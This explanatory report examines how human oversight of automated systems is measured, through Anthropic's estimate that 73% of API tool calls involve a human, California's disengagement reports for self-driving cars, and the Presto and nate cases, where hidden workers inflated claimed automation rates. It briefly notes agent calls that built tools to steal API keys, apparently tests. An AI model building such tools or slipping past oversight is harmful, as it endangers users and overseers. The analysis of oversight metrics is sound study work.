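Anthropic and OpenAI can log what users do in their own products, Claude Code and Codex. Many other agents run in products that customers build on an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives replies. For these agents, Anthropic estimated in its February 2026 study that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop in some way. The estimate covers thousands of customers, but it measures whether a person seemed to be present, not whether anyone intervened.

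### Why Anthropic classified single calls

Suppose a travel company builds an agent to handle refunds. The company's software sends a traveller's message to Claude, and Claude replies with a tool call to look up the booking. The software runs the lookup and sends the result back in a new request. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the API is stateless by default. It keeps nothing between requests, so the software must resend the whole conversation each time. A refund that takes six tool calls, one after another, reaches Anthropic as seven separate requests.

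Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link the requests into sessions. Matching the text repeated between requests doesn't always work, because customers can shorten or rewrite the history and can even write Claude's earlier replies themselves. A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation in a thread, but the thread expires five minutes after its last request. If a clerk took ten minutes to approve a refund, the thread would expire before the job resumed.

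Anthropic therefore drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had Claude classify each one using the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that call. This context often shows a good deal about how the agent works, but not what happened after the call. If the clerk refused the refund, her refusal would appear only in a later request.

Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

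These percentages show little about how the three properties overlap. At least 7% of calls had a safeguard but no human, and between 0% and 20% had neither. Only about 8,000 calls were irreversible actions, so all of them could fall within the 27% where Claude detected no human. Anthropic calls its numbers reassuring because most actions are low-risk and reversible and humans are usually in the loop, but knowing how often a human was in the loop for irreversible actions would be more reassuring.

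### Less involvement on complex tasks

A human appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's two explanations are that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

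The first explanation is plausible for approvals, since a person can check six actions but probably not 600. But someone who has stopped approving each action may still be following the work, and whether that counts as involvement depends on the information available to the classifier. The second explanation relies on data from Claude Code because Anthropic cannot measure users' experience on the API.

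Classification errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose the true share of calls with a human involved was the same for simple and complex tasks, and Claude correctly labelled every call that involved a human. The true share could then be no higher than the 67% reported for complex tasks, so at least 33% of calls on simple tasks would have had no human involved. To reach the 87% reported for simple tasks, Claude would have had to mislabel at least 61% of those calls (20 of the 33 percentage points).

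### When the classifier sees a human who is not there

Smaller errors do affect the overall figure. In manual checks, Anthropic found that Claude was nearly always correct when it reported no human, but that it sometimes reported one where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words even though nobody is directing the agent. For example, if the travel company's agent sorts customer reviews overnight, every request contains human writing, but the reviewers are not supervising the agent.

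Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound on human involvement. The first result of the manual checks justifies this. If 2% of the "no human" labels were wrong, correcting them would add only about half a percentage point to the 73%, while correcting calls wrongly labeled as involving a human could subtract much more.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It works like the earlier adjustment to SWE-chat's pushback rate, but with separate error rates for calls with a human and calls without. Suppose that Claude finds every real case but mislabels 20% of the calls without a human, and let *h* be the true share with one:

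*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*) = 73%

*h* = (0.73 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 66%

At an error rate of 5%, the true share would be 72%, and at 50% it would be 46%. One footnote in Anthropic's post says that Claude "sometimes" saw a human who was not there, and another says that it "often" overestimated involvement. Neither word gives a numerical error rate to use in the formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the correction is exact only when the error rates are known.

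An error rate from a small test set might not apply to customers' calls. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on estimating how much harmful content people see, warns that such rates mislead when the items a classifier finds hardest also carry the most weight. Suppose Claude wrongly labels 5% of ordinary calls without a human as involving one, but makes this mistake on every call by agents that sort reviews. If Anthropic's test set contained no such agents, Anthropic would measure an error rate of 5% and correct the share of calls involving a human from 73% to 72%. But if those agents made a fifth of customers' calls without a human, the real error rate would be 24% and the true share 64%.

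The same paper shows that false positives distort estimates of rare things the most. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible, the true share of irreversible actions would be 0.3%, less than half the published 0.8%.

Anthropic can check some labels more easily in its own product. In its June study of Claude Code, it compared the classifier's labels with automatic records of each session, and the records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. No comparable record shows whether a person was watching a customer's agent.

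Outside researchers have not been able to check the API figure either. In 2026, Anthropic ran questions for three outside groups on samples of user conversations, but the pilot excluded API customers, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The appendix also warns that if a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even when the evidence is thin. The February study reduced this risk by letting Claude answer "not inferable", but the share of calls involving a human then depends on whether the unclear calls are included in the total. If 73 calls in 100 involve a human and 10 are unclear, the share is 73% of all calls but 81% of those with an answer.

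### Counting calls or counting deployments

Even if the classifier made no errors, the 73% would be a share of tool calls, not of agents. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so an agent that makes a thousand calls has a hundred times the weight of one that makes ten.

Imagine 100 deployments. Ninety-nine make 10 calls each, all supervised, and one makes 1,000 calls with nobody involved. Supervised calls then make up:

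990 / 1,990 = 50%

So 99% of deployments are supervised, but only about half of calls are. If instead the busy deployment is supervised and the 99 small ones are not, about 50% of calls are still supervised, but only 1% of deployments are. A rate per call is therefore almost no guide to how most customers set up their agents.

The supervised share of calls measures how much of the agents' activity involves a human, so it is the better measure for someone worried about the total volume of unsupervised actions. It is also sensitive to a few large customers. If the busy unsupervised deployment in the first example moved to another company's model, the supervised share of calls on Anthropic's API would jump from 50% to 100%, even though no one had started supervising anything new.

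Software engineering accounts for nearly half of all calls in the real sample, and Anthropic notes that coding agents are overrepresented because they edit files repeatedly. The 73% figure could therefore overstate how common human involvement is among deployments if programmers tend to stay with their agents while they work, or understate it if many of those calls come from automated coding jobs.

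### Present is not the same as intervening

A human can be involved in every call but rarely intervene. Suppose the travel company's clerk must approve each refund, and she approves 93% of them, the rate at which Claude Code users approved permission prompts in Anthropic's March figures. A human is involved in 100% of these calls, but the intervention rate is 7%. If she stops reading the requests and approves them all, the intervention rate falls to zero and the involvement rate stays at 100%.

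A second company that lets its agent issue refunds with nobody present would also have an intervention rate of zero. The API figure can distinguish the two companies because it measures human presence, but it can't show whether a clerk who is present reads the refund requests.

An agent may run without a human because its task is too routine to need one, rather than because the agent is impressive. Claude also rated the autonomy of the calls from 1 to 10, with higher scores for agents that seemed to operate more independently. Anthropic then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working averaged 8.0, and automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6.

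A third thing a classifier might measure is how much the AI needs a human. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, asks a model to place each conversation on a five-level scale of human control, with a sixth option for cases it cannot assess. Some levels describe the AI's needs: at one, it "needs minimal human input for optimal performance", and at another, it cannot function without continuous human involvement. The clerk who approves every refund because company policy requires it is always present, but the agent may not need her. Her case would be hard to place on this scale, though easy to classify in Anthropic's study.

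Work can be automated and still involve a human, so the 73% is compatible with an earlier finding about automation. In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses of its API followed automation patterns, in which people hand over a task instead of working through it with Claude. The clerk's company, for example, has automated its refunds and kept a human in the loop, so it could count towards both percentages.

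Anthropic now has a product that could directly record interventions by API customers. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a hosted service, in beta, that runs the agent for the customer and keeps the full history of each session. Anthropic's *Session event stream* lists stopping the agent mid-task and approving or denying a tool call as separate kinds of event. Anthropic could count these events without using a model to infer whether a human was involved. As with interrupted turns in Codex, it would still have to check whether a person stopped the agent, because the customer's software could do so automatically. The service is meant for long-running tasks, so its users would not represent everyone who builds on the API.

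### Review and tests that Anthropic cannot see

Some human review leaves no trace in the requests that reach Anthropic. Claude's call to the travel company's refund tool looks the same whether the company's software pays the money at once or queues the refund for a manager to check the next morning. Anthropic acknowledges that humans may later review the actions of an agent that appears to operate autonomously.

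The 73% is an upper bound only on the human involvement visible to Claude, so the full extent of human review may be greater. If the true visible share were 66% and people later reviewed a quarter of the remaining calls, the total would be about 75%. A review queue also affects the count of irreversible actions, since an email waiting for approval can still be deleted.

Anthropic also cannot tell whether an action was real. Some agents placed cryptocurrency trades, but the company does not know whether the trades went through. One of the riskiest groups of calls involved building tools to steal API keys, disguised as normal software features. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were tests of how an AI system behaves.

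Such tests could lower the measured rate of human involvement, because software can run thousands of them with nobody present. They could also help to explain why involvement was lower on complex tasks, a possibility that Anthropic's two explanations leave out. One of its examples of complex work is finding previously unknown security flaws without human help, which is just what a security evaluation might ask of an agent. Suppose that humans were involved in 87% of real calls at every level of complexity and in none of the tests, and that all the tests were complex. Let *t* be the share of complex calls that came from tests:

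0.87(1 − *t*) = 67%

The solution is *t* = 23%. If 23% of the complex calls were tests, they would account for the entire gap, and people would be supervising simple and complex real work equally often.

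## Self-driving cars: California's disengagement reports

Anthropic had to infer from text whether a person was involved in its API customers' work, but companies testing self-driving cars in California were legally required to count interventions. From 2014, they had to record every disengagement (a switch from automated to human driving that met the regulator's definition) and report the total each year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Journalists divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and ranked companies by the result. The DMV abolished the reports in April 2026 because it no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety.

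### What the rule required

Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, switching off autonomous mode counted as a disengagement if the technology had detected a failure or if safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. If the car had no driver, a deactivation counted when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. For each disengagement, companies had to report the type of road, the circumstances, and who or what had initiated it. They also had to report how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode every month.

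Seven companies had to file their first reports by 1 January 2016, according to ITS International's *Autonomous car data released* (2016). Bosch reported 625 disengagements in 942 miles, or one every 1.5 miles. Google, whose car project became Waymo later in 2016, reported 341 in 424,331 miles, or one every 1,244 miles.

Most switches to manual driving went unreported. In its next filing, Waymo (2016) said that its cars left autonomous mode "many thousands" of times a year, but it reported only 124 disengagements. The DMV had adopted the narrow definition so that companies would not report "each common or routine disengagement", but each company decided for itself which ones were routine. If Waymo's cars had left autonomous mode 5,000 times, for example, reporting every instance would have lowered its figure from 5,128 miles per disengagement to 127.

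### A ranking by miles per disengagement

Companies helped publicize the figure. In February 2019, Waymo (2019) announced that it had driven 11,017 miles per disengagement in 2018, up from 5,595 the year before, and presented the improvement as evidence that its cars were handling a wider variety of situations. The same month, the California DMV (2019) warned that the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another".

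The press compared them anyway, partly because it had little else to go on. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. These are some of the official figures that The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California* (2020) compiled for reporting years that end in November:

| Company | Miles per disengagement, 2018 | Miles per disengagement, 2019 | Miles driven, 2019 | Disengagements, 2019 |
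|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 206 | 18,050 | 108,300 | 6 |
| Waymo | 11,017 | 13,219 | 1,454,137 | 110 |
| Cruise | 5,205 | 12,221 | 831,040 | 68 |
| AutoX | 191 | 10,685 | 32,054 | 3 |
| Zoox | 1,923 | 1,596 | 67,015 | 42 |
| Apple | 1.1 | 118 | 7,544 | 64 |
| Toyota Research Institute | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1,817 | 2,947 |

Pandaily's *Chinese Companies Among Best Performers in California DMV’s Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Reports* reported that Baidu had overtaken Waymo as the best-performing company for the first time. Baidu recorded six disengagements, and three more would have put it third, behind Waymo and Cruise. A company with Waymo's disengagement rate would average about eight over Baidu's mileage, and would have six or fewer about 29% of the time by chance. Even if every company had counted disengagements the same way, the data could not have shown which of the two was ahead.

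The next year's figures were 29,945 miles for Waymo, 28,520 for Cruise and 20,367 for AutoX (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*).

By then, the two leaders, Cruise and Waymo, had both rejected the measure. In January 2020, Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, called it a "myth" that disengagements meaningfully signal whether a car is ready for commercial use. Figures the DMV published a month later showed that Cruise's miles per disengagement had more than doubled, so he was not excusing a bad result. Waymo, which had publicised its rate a year earlier, posted in February 2020 that the measure gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities.

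Waymo's objection went further than the DMV's. The Robot Report considered the ranking unreliable but still used the figures to see whether each company had improved on its previous year. Waymo replied that its California driving was mostly engineering development, and that its figures would fluctuate with the timing of software releases and the choice of location, which "invalidates time-series comparisons". If that is right, it also undermines Waymo's own 2019 announcement. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the companies' objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, because the companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement.

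That complaint had some basis. In 2018, the DMV made companies add detail to vague reports, and the campaign group Consumer Watchdog counted eight supplements. Waymo's earlier filing attributed 101 of its 124 disengagements in 2016 to a "software discrepancy", an "unwanted maneuver" or a "perception discrepancy", labels that do not show whether the car had nearly hit someone.

### Choosing the roads

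Companies also chose where to drive. In 2016, most of Waymo's autonomous miles in California were on suburban streets in and around Mountain View, while Cruise later did all its California testing in San Francisco. Drivers generally intervene less on highways and in less populated areas, so changing the route can alter the disengagement rate as much as changing the software.

Suppose a car averages one disengagement every 1,000 miles downtown and one every 20,000 miles on the freeway. If it drives 50,000 miles on each, it will have 52.5 disengagements on average, or one every 1,905 miles. If the company switches to 10,000 miles downtown and 90,000 on the freeway, it will have 14.5, or one every 6,897 miles. The published figure more than triples, although the car is no better on either kind of road.

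In a post covered by Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Vogt accused companies of limiting disengagements by picking demonstration routes carefully, avoiding areas with cyclists and pedestrians, and restricting the manoeuvres their cars would attempt. A company that tested in harder conditions would look worse. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and Consumer Watchdog said the data was not "a vote of confidence" in a service that planned to use Nuro's technology. The software may have deteriorated, but a move to harder roads would also have lowered the figure.

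A company could also test where it did not have to report. The rules covered only public roads in California and excluded simulation, private tracks and systems below Level 3, the lowest level on the industry's scale at which the car does all the driving while its system is engaged. For 2019, Tesla reported no disengagements in 12.2 autonomous miles, all driven on a single trip around Palo Alto. Arizona and Florida attracted testing partly because they had no disclosure requirements.

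Companies also did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which a commercial service needs, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The reports therefore left out commercial driving, where a car's independence mattered most to the public.

### The cost of a cautious driver

Anyone judged by miles per disengagement has a reason to intervene less. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora and former head of Google's car project, told Claims Journal that the measure creates an "odd incentive" because drivers feel pressure when deciding what to do.

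For example, suppose that a test car covers 100,000 miles and makes its driver uneasy 100 times. In 90 of those cases, the car would crash one time in 1,000 if the driver did nothing. In the other ten, it would crash one time in 20. A driver who always takes over records one disengagement every 1,000 miles. A driver who takes over only in the ten worst cases records one every 10,000 miles, but adds the following number of expected crashes:

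90 × 0.001 = 0.09

The company's figure improves tenfold, and there is a 91% chance that no crash reveals the extra risk that year. Managers don't have to order drivers to hold back, since praising the team with the best figure may be enough. However, Urmson gave no example of a driver who had held back, so there is stronger evidence that the incentive exists than that it changes what drivers do.

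Waymo, by contrast, told its test drivers to take over if they had any doubt about safety, and also to make the ride more comfortable or keep traffic moving. Its engineers replayed each takeover in a simulator to predict what the car would have done by itself, and ran thousands of variations with different speeds and angles. If a company reports only the takeovers that its simulations indicate were necessary, cautious drivers no longer inflate the figure. But outsiders then have to trust the simulator, including its predictions of how pedestrians and other drivers would have behaved.

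The DMV could not have solved this problem by rewording the definition, because counting every takeover penalises caution, and counting only the necessary ones requires someone to judge what would have happened otherwise. The company has the data to make that judgment, but it also has an interest in the result.

### What researchers found in the reports

In *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021) had to assess the reports from 2014 to 2019 by hand to turn them into a usable dataset. An earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements* by Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), examined what triggered disengagements and found several shortcomings in the regulations.

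Studies that separated automatic disengagements from manual ones found different trends for each. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews research in which automatic disengagements fell as companies gained experience, while drivers continued to take over at a high rate. The drivers may still not have trusted the cars. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, had linked manual takeovers to a lack of trust. *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, by the vehicle inspection company DEKRA, suggests instead that experienced drivers had learned the system's limits. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for why experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often.

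*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that disengagements may become rarer as drivers come to trust a car, even if the underlying system has not changed, and that the threshold for an automatic disengagement may also change.

That second possibility matters for one of the most impressive early results, a 75% fall in Waymo's rate between its first two reports, from 0.80 to 0.20 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Almost all of the fall came from failures that the car detected in itself, which dropped from 0.64 to 0.07. Necessary takeovers by drivers fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. More reliable sensors and wiring would have reduced self-detected failures, but so would a more lenient threshold, which Waymo controlled. Waymo described its thresholds as conservative, but its filing does not show whether they stayed the same.

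DEKRA also reports that drivers initiated more than 80% of disengagements between 2014 and 2019, many of them as a precaution. This percentage is a poor guide to the leading companies, because companies that drove few miles can account for most of the disengagements. In the 2019 data, Toyota Research Institute, Mercedes-Benz and Lyft drove 2% of the miles and reported about 71% of the disengagements, while Waymo and Cruise drove 79% of the miles and reported 2%. Weighting each disengagement equally therefore produces results that mostly reflect companies whose cars needed frequent help or that reported nearly every disengagement.

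### What replaced the reports in 2026

The DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, as it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The last annual disengagement report, published that February, covered the year to November 2025. Companies had 120 days from when the rules took effect to start the new reporting, so the deadline was late August 2026 if the rules took effect on adoption.

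During tests with a driver, companies must now report each time the driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. They must also report hard braking during tests, the miles driven, and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves or drives it. Most of these requirements also cover commercial operation, the largest gap in the old reports.

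In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV accepts the industry's argument that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons and are less directly connected to safety than the new measures. It describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The old definition was much narrower, and the DMV had chosen it specifically to exclude routine events. This discrepancy suggests that the rule was hard to apply consistently.

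Companies had asked for the change, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, and they benefit from the end of an embarrassing public ranking. Their criticism of the measure was still sound, but the new failure reports require a similar decision from them. If a driver takes the wheel because the car has misjudged a cyclist while all its parts are working, the company has to decide whether the misjudgement was a system failure.

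Reporting hard braking requires no such decision. A company must report an event if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The count is relevant to safety because 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The count is still ambiguous, since a car may brake hard because it falsely detected an obstacle or because a child ran into the road.

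### Help from outside the car

A car with no driver on board can still get human help by radio link, and most of that help never counted as a disengagement. The Assembly's paper distinguishes a *remote driver*, who does some or all of the driving in real time, from a *remote assistant*, who gives the car information, advice or a revised goal while the car continues to drive itself.

Suppose a driverless car stops behind a delivery van and sends a request to cross the centre line to pass. A remote assistant checks the camera images and approves, and the car steers around the van. This is not a disengagement because autonomous mode stays on throughout. Similarly, a coding agent's clarification question does not add to a count of interruptions. If a remote driver had steered the car past the van, a human would have taken over the driving. That could have counted as a disengagement, since the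 old form listed a remote operator among those who could initiate one.

Juliussen (2024) observes in *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* that companies reported few disengagements for driverless cars, because only hardware and software problems cause them when there is no safety driver. The count would be just as low if remote assistants had advised the cars on every trip, so it does not necessarily mean that the cars rarely needed people.

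Robotaxi companies acknowledge that they use remote assistance, whereas the drive-through system Presto and the shopping app nate were marketed as automated but relied on hidden workers. An average rate can still hide how much a fleet depends on remote assistance. If each car needed help 2% of the time, one assistant could in theory serve 50 cars, but only if no two needed help at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went out and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

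The new reports would miss some events of this kind. The California Assembly cites the power cut as an example of immobilization but adds that the cars eventually completed their trips. Under the definition, a car that resumes driving after a long wait or advice from a remote assistant has not been immobilized, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it.

### Crashes as the measure

The most direct way to find out whether a car drives safely is to count its crashes, but early test fleets had not driven far enough. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a 2016 paper that asked how many miles it would take to demonstrate a self-driving car's reliability. The answer is discouraging for rare events. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive the following distance without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower:

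−ln(0.05) × 100 million ≈ 300 million miles

That would have taken more than 470 years at Waymo's 2016 pace on Californian roads. Disengagements were an attractive measure despite their faults because they happened often enough to be counted.

Waymo has since driven enough miles to compare its cars with human drivers on more common outcomes. The Assembly's paper reports that the company drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, almost a hundred times its California total for 2016. Waymo (2025) compares its cars' crashes with a benchmark for human drivers and reports a separate result for crashes that cause serious injury or worse.

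Unlike disengagement counts, a comparison of crash rates with human drivers does not depend on a test driver's caution or a manager's judgment about whether a takeover was necessary. The result still depends on which human drivers are chosen, since a fleet on quiet streets would look safe beside a national average. Waymo publishes its mileage by location together with crash data, so outsiders can examine the comparison. Waymo explains in its method notes that it left two cities out of its combined result because it had driven too few miles there.

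Crash rates also reflect remote assistance, since they measure the safety of the whole service. That is an advantage for passengers and pedestrians. But a car that requested remote advice every mile could have the same crash rate as one that never did, so even an excellent safety record does not show how autonomous a car is.

### Miles and tasks

Publishers of intervention rates for software agents face many of the same problems, but California's figures had a common unit, the mile. Although miles vary in difficulty, an analyst can sort them by road type, speed limit and weather and compare similar driving. A coding agent's turn can involve fixing a date format or writing a compiler, and there is no agreed way to measure how much harder one task is than the other.

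Self-driving cars can also be compared with human drivers, because the authorities record crashes and the distance people drive. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how often programmers working without AI break one part of a program while fixing another.

Test drivers also usually have to make corrections sooner than users of coding agents. Dixit and colleagues found that test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to take control after a disengagement, and a driver who waits to see how a dangerous manoeuvre turns out may be too late. Users of coding agents can usually wait until the turn is over, and in the SWE-chat logs they mostly did. Counting takeovers can therefore capture most of a test driver's corrections, but counting interruptions can't capture most of a programmer's. Faulty code can also go unnoticed for months, while an injury crash is hard to overlook, so an outcome measure for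 software agents would also depend on somebody finding the damage.

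## Presto and nate: hidden workers behind claimed automation rates

In California's disengagement reports, the person who took over from the car was usually a test driver sitting in it. Presto Automation, which sold a voice agent for restaurant drive-throughs, told investors that the agent handled more than 95% of orders without intervention. It did not tell them that it had counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by the workers in the Philippines and India who were entering the orders. US authorities allege that the founder of the shopping app nate claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% when people were completing virtually every purchase by hand.

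Presto settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, without admitting or denying the agency's findings. The claims against nate's founder, Albert Saniger, are still allegations, and he has pleaded not guilty.

### What Presto counted

According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the original version of Presto's own drive-through technology turned a driver's words into text and displayed them to an off-site worker, who entered the order. The system then read a confirmation back to the driver. The software could not process any order without the worker. But nobody in the restaurant had to step in, so Presto could count the order as completed without intervention.

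Presto began installing this version in September 2022. Until then, all its voice units had used technology from another company, Hi Auto, and units with Hi Auto's technology stayed in service at Presto's largest customer. In investor presentations from January 2022 to January 2023, Presto reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at that customer's restaurants. In the last one, it also claimed "non-intervention" rates consistently above 95%. In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto stated that its product eliminated human order taking.

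The SEC found that Presto's claim about eliminating human order taking was false and that its rates were misleading. It did not find that Presto had miscounted, so the rates may have been accurate measures of how often restaurant staff stepped in. Investors had no way of knowing that the rates covered only restaurant staff. One analyst who followed the stock had assumed that they included intervention by any human.

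In October 2022, one Presto executive warned colleagues against telling customers about an "automation rate" because the term implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023, another objected that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95% to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

It is less clear how much human help the Hi Auto units needed. The SEC's figures for off-site help cover only Presto's own technology. Presto's executives understood that human agents supported the Hi Auto units to some extent, but Presto had not verified the rates Hi Auto supplied and did not know in detail how much human work contributed to them.

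### Three filings in three months

Presto corrected its account in late 2023, after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In August of that year, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*, the company was still saying that Presto Voice took more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention". It would be hard to argue that this wording referred only to restaurant staff. The SEC's findings do not include this statement because they cover only those made up to May 2023.

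| Filing in 2023 | What Presto disclosed |
|---|---|
| 11 October | Off-site workers enter, review, validate and correct orders |
| 17 November | Over 70% of orders need such a worker |
| 14 December | The 70% applies only to a few restaurants piloting a newer version; at most of the others, the figure is 100% |

In the December filing, Presto also reported an average non-intervention rate of 85% across all restaurants using its own technology, with 95% or more only at certain locations. Presto may have earlier reported the rate for only its best restaurants, or the rate may have fallen as it added new ones.

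At the restaurants with the original version, staff might have stayed out of 85% of orders, but the share completed with no human help was zero. At the pilot restaurants, about 30% of orders needed no off-site worker. If staff there also stayed out of 85%, the share that nobody helped with depends on how far the two kinds of help overlapped. If staff and off-site workers never helped with the same order, it was:

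100% − 70% − 15% = 15%

Even the most advanced version completed at most 30% of orders by itself, which would be the rate if every order that needed staff also needed an off-site worker.

### Why the hidden workers raised the rate

A restaurant manager can use a count of staff interventions to see how often someone has to stop making food and take over an order. Investors need to know whether serving more restaurants means paying more people to enter orders, but Presto gave them the count of staff interventions under a name that suggested it measured this.

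The off-site workers also improved the non-intervention rate. When one of them corrected a misheard order, the mistake never reached the restaurant's staff, so a larger off-site workforce could raise the rate even if the software did not improve. In January 2022, before Presto had deployed its own technology, an executive wrote that accuracy was "not a major concern" with humans in the loop and could reach 95% or more.

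Removing those workers can have the opposite effect. Verdict Foodservice reported on a version called Pure AI, which has no off-site workers and passes an order to restaurant staff when it cannot process it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a restaurant takes 1,000 orders:

| | With off-site workers | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Orders needing off-site workers | 1,000 | 0 |
| Orders needing restaurant staff | 150 | 200 |
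| Reported non-intervention rate | 85% | 80% |
| Orders completed with no human help | 0 | 800 |

The reported rate gets worse even though the agent now completes 800 orders alone, up from none. A company that judged its engineers by this rate would discourage them from making the product more autonomous.

### What the authorities allege about nate

A shopper who found a pair of trainers on a retailer's website could tap "buy" once in the nate app, and AI would supposedly select the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase. In its civil complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that Saniger raised over $42 million from investors while misrepresenting how the app worked.

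In February 2020, an employee of an investment fund asked him for nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". According to the complaint, he replied that nate's success rate ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% for the company's target audiences and the sites they used most. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders manually at the time.

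His answer excluded problems such as declined cards and out-of-stock products, which is reasonable because those failures are not the software's fault. It also assumed a user base that "fairly represents the entire world". But the employee had asked about the present, and a rate for hypothetical users doesn't measure automation on the orders nate was receiving.

In June 2021, the month nate closed its next funding round, an employee confirmed to Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, also alleges that the rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases. Saniger allegedly told investors that the app was fully automated except for "edge cases", restricted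 access to an internal dashboard that showed the real automation rate, and told employees that the data was a trade secret.

The app could seem automatic to a shopper whether software or a contractor completed the order, since she taps once and the trainers arrive. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that 100% of purchases needed no further action from the customer, even if a contractor typed in every address. Saniger is accused of something more serious, because nate's pitch to investors described an assistant that worked "without human intervention". Presto reported a real count under a misleading name, but if the allegations are true, Saniger gave a figure unrelated to what nate's software was doing.

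According to the SEC, nate began completing a significant portion of purchases without manual work in autumn 2021, but it used bots, scripts that worked only on the websites they were built for. Saniger had told investors that bots crash whenever a merchant adds a product or changes its design. From then on, nate could have truthfully reported an automation rate well above zero without having the AI it was selling. Even an accurate count of human interventions can't be used to tell a script for the most popular shops from an agent that can buy from any shop.

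In June 2022, a news article cast doubt on the nate app's use of AI. A planned funding round failed, and nate closed in January 2023.

### Where the cases stand and what the law requires

Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025 with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carrying a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC's parallel civil case seeks financial penalties, repayment of gains and a ban on his serving as a company officer or director. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and his $250,000 bond allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

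Both cases were still at an early stage in June 2026, when the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed them in *The First Real Test* (2026). Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due that September, and the court had set a status conference for 5 November. The civil case had moved more slowly because the SEC had to serve Saniger in Spain, and its first conference was scheduled for 26 June.

The SEC ended Presto's case by ordering the company to commit no further violations. Perera (2025), in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*, describes the settlement as non-monetary. The SEC took into account the company's poor finances, its cooperation and the corrections it had made. By then Presto had sold its assets, and the business continued under the name Presto Phoenix, as Mira (2025) reported in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*.

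One of the provisions Presto violated prohibits obtaining money through misleading statements in the sale of securities, and even negligence can violate it. A company can therefore be liable for a carelessly labelled intervention rate even if nobody meant to deceive. The SEC also found that Presto had no established process for checking its filings and that nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy. The SEC makes a more serious allegation against Saniger, that he knew his statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

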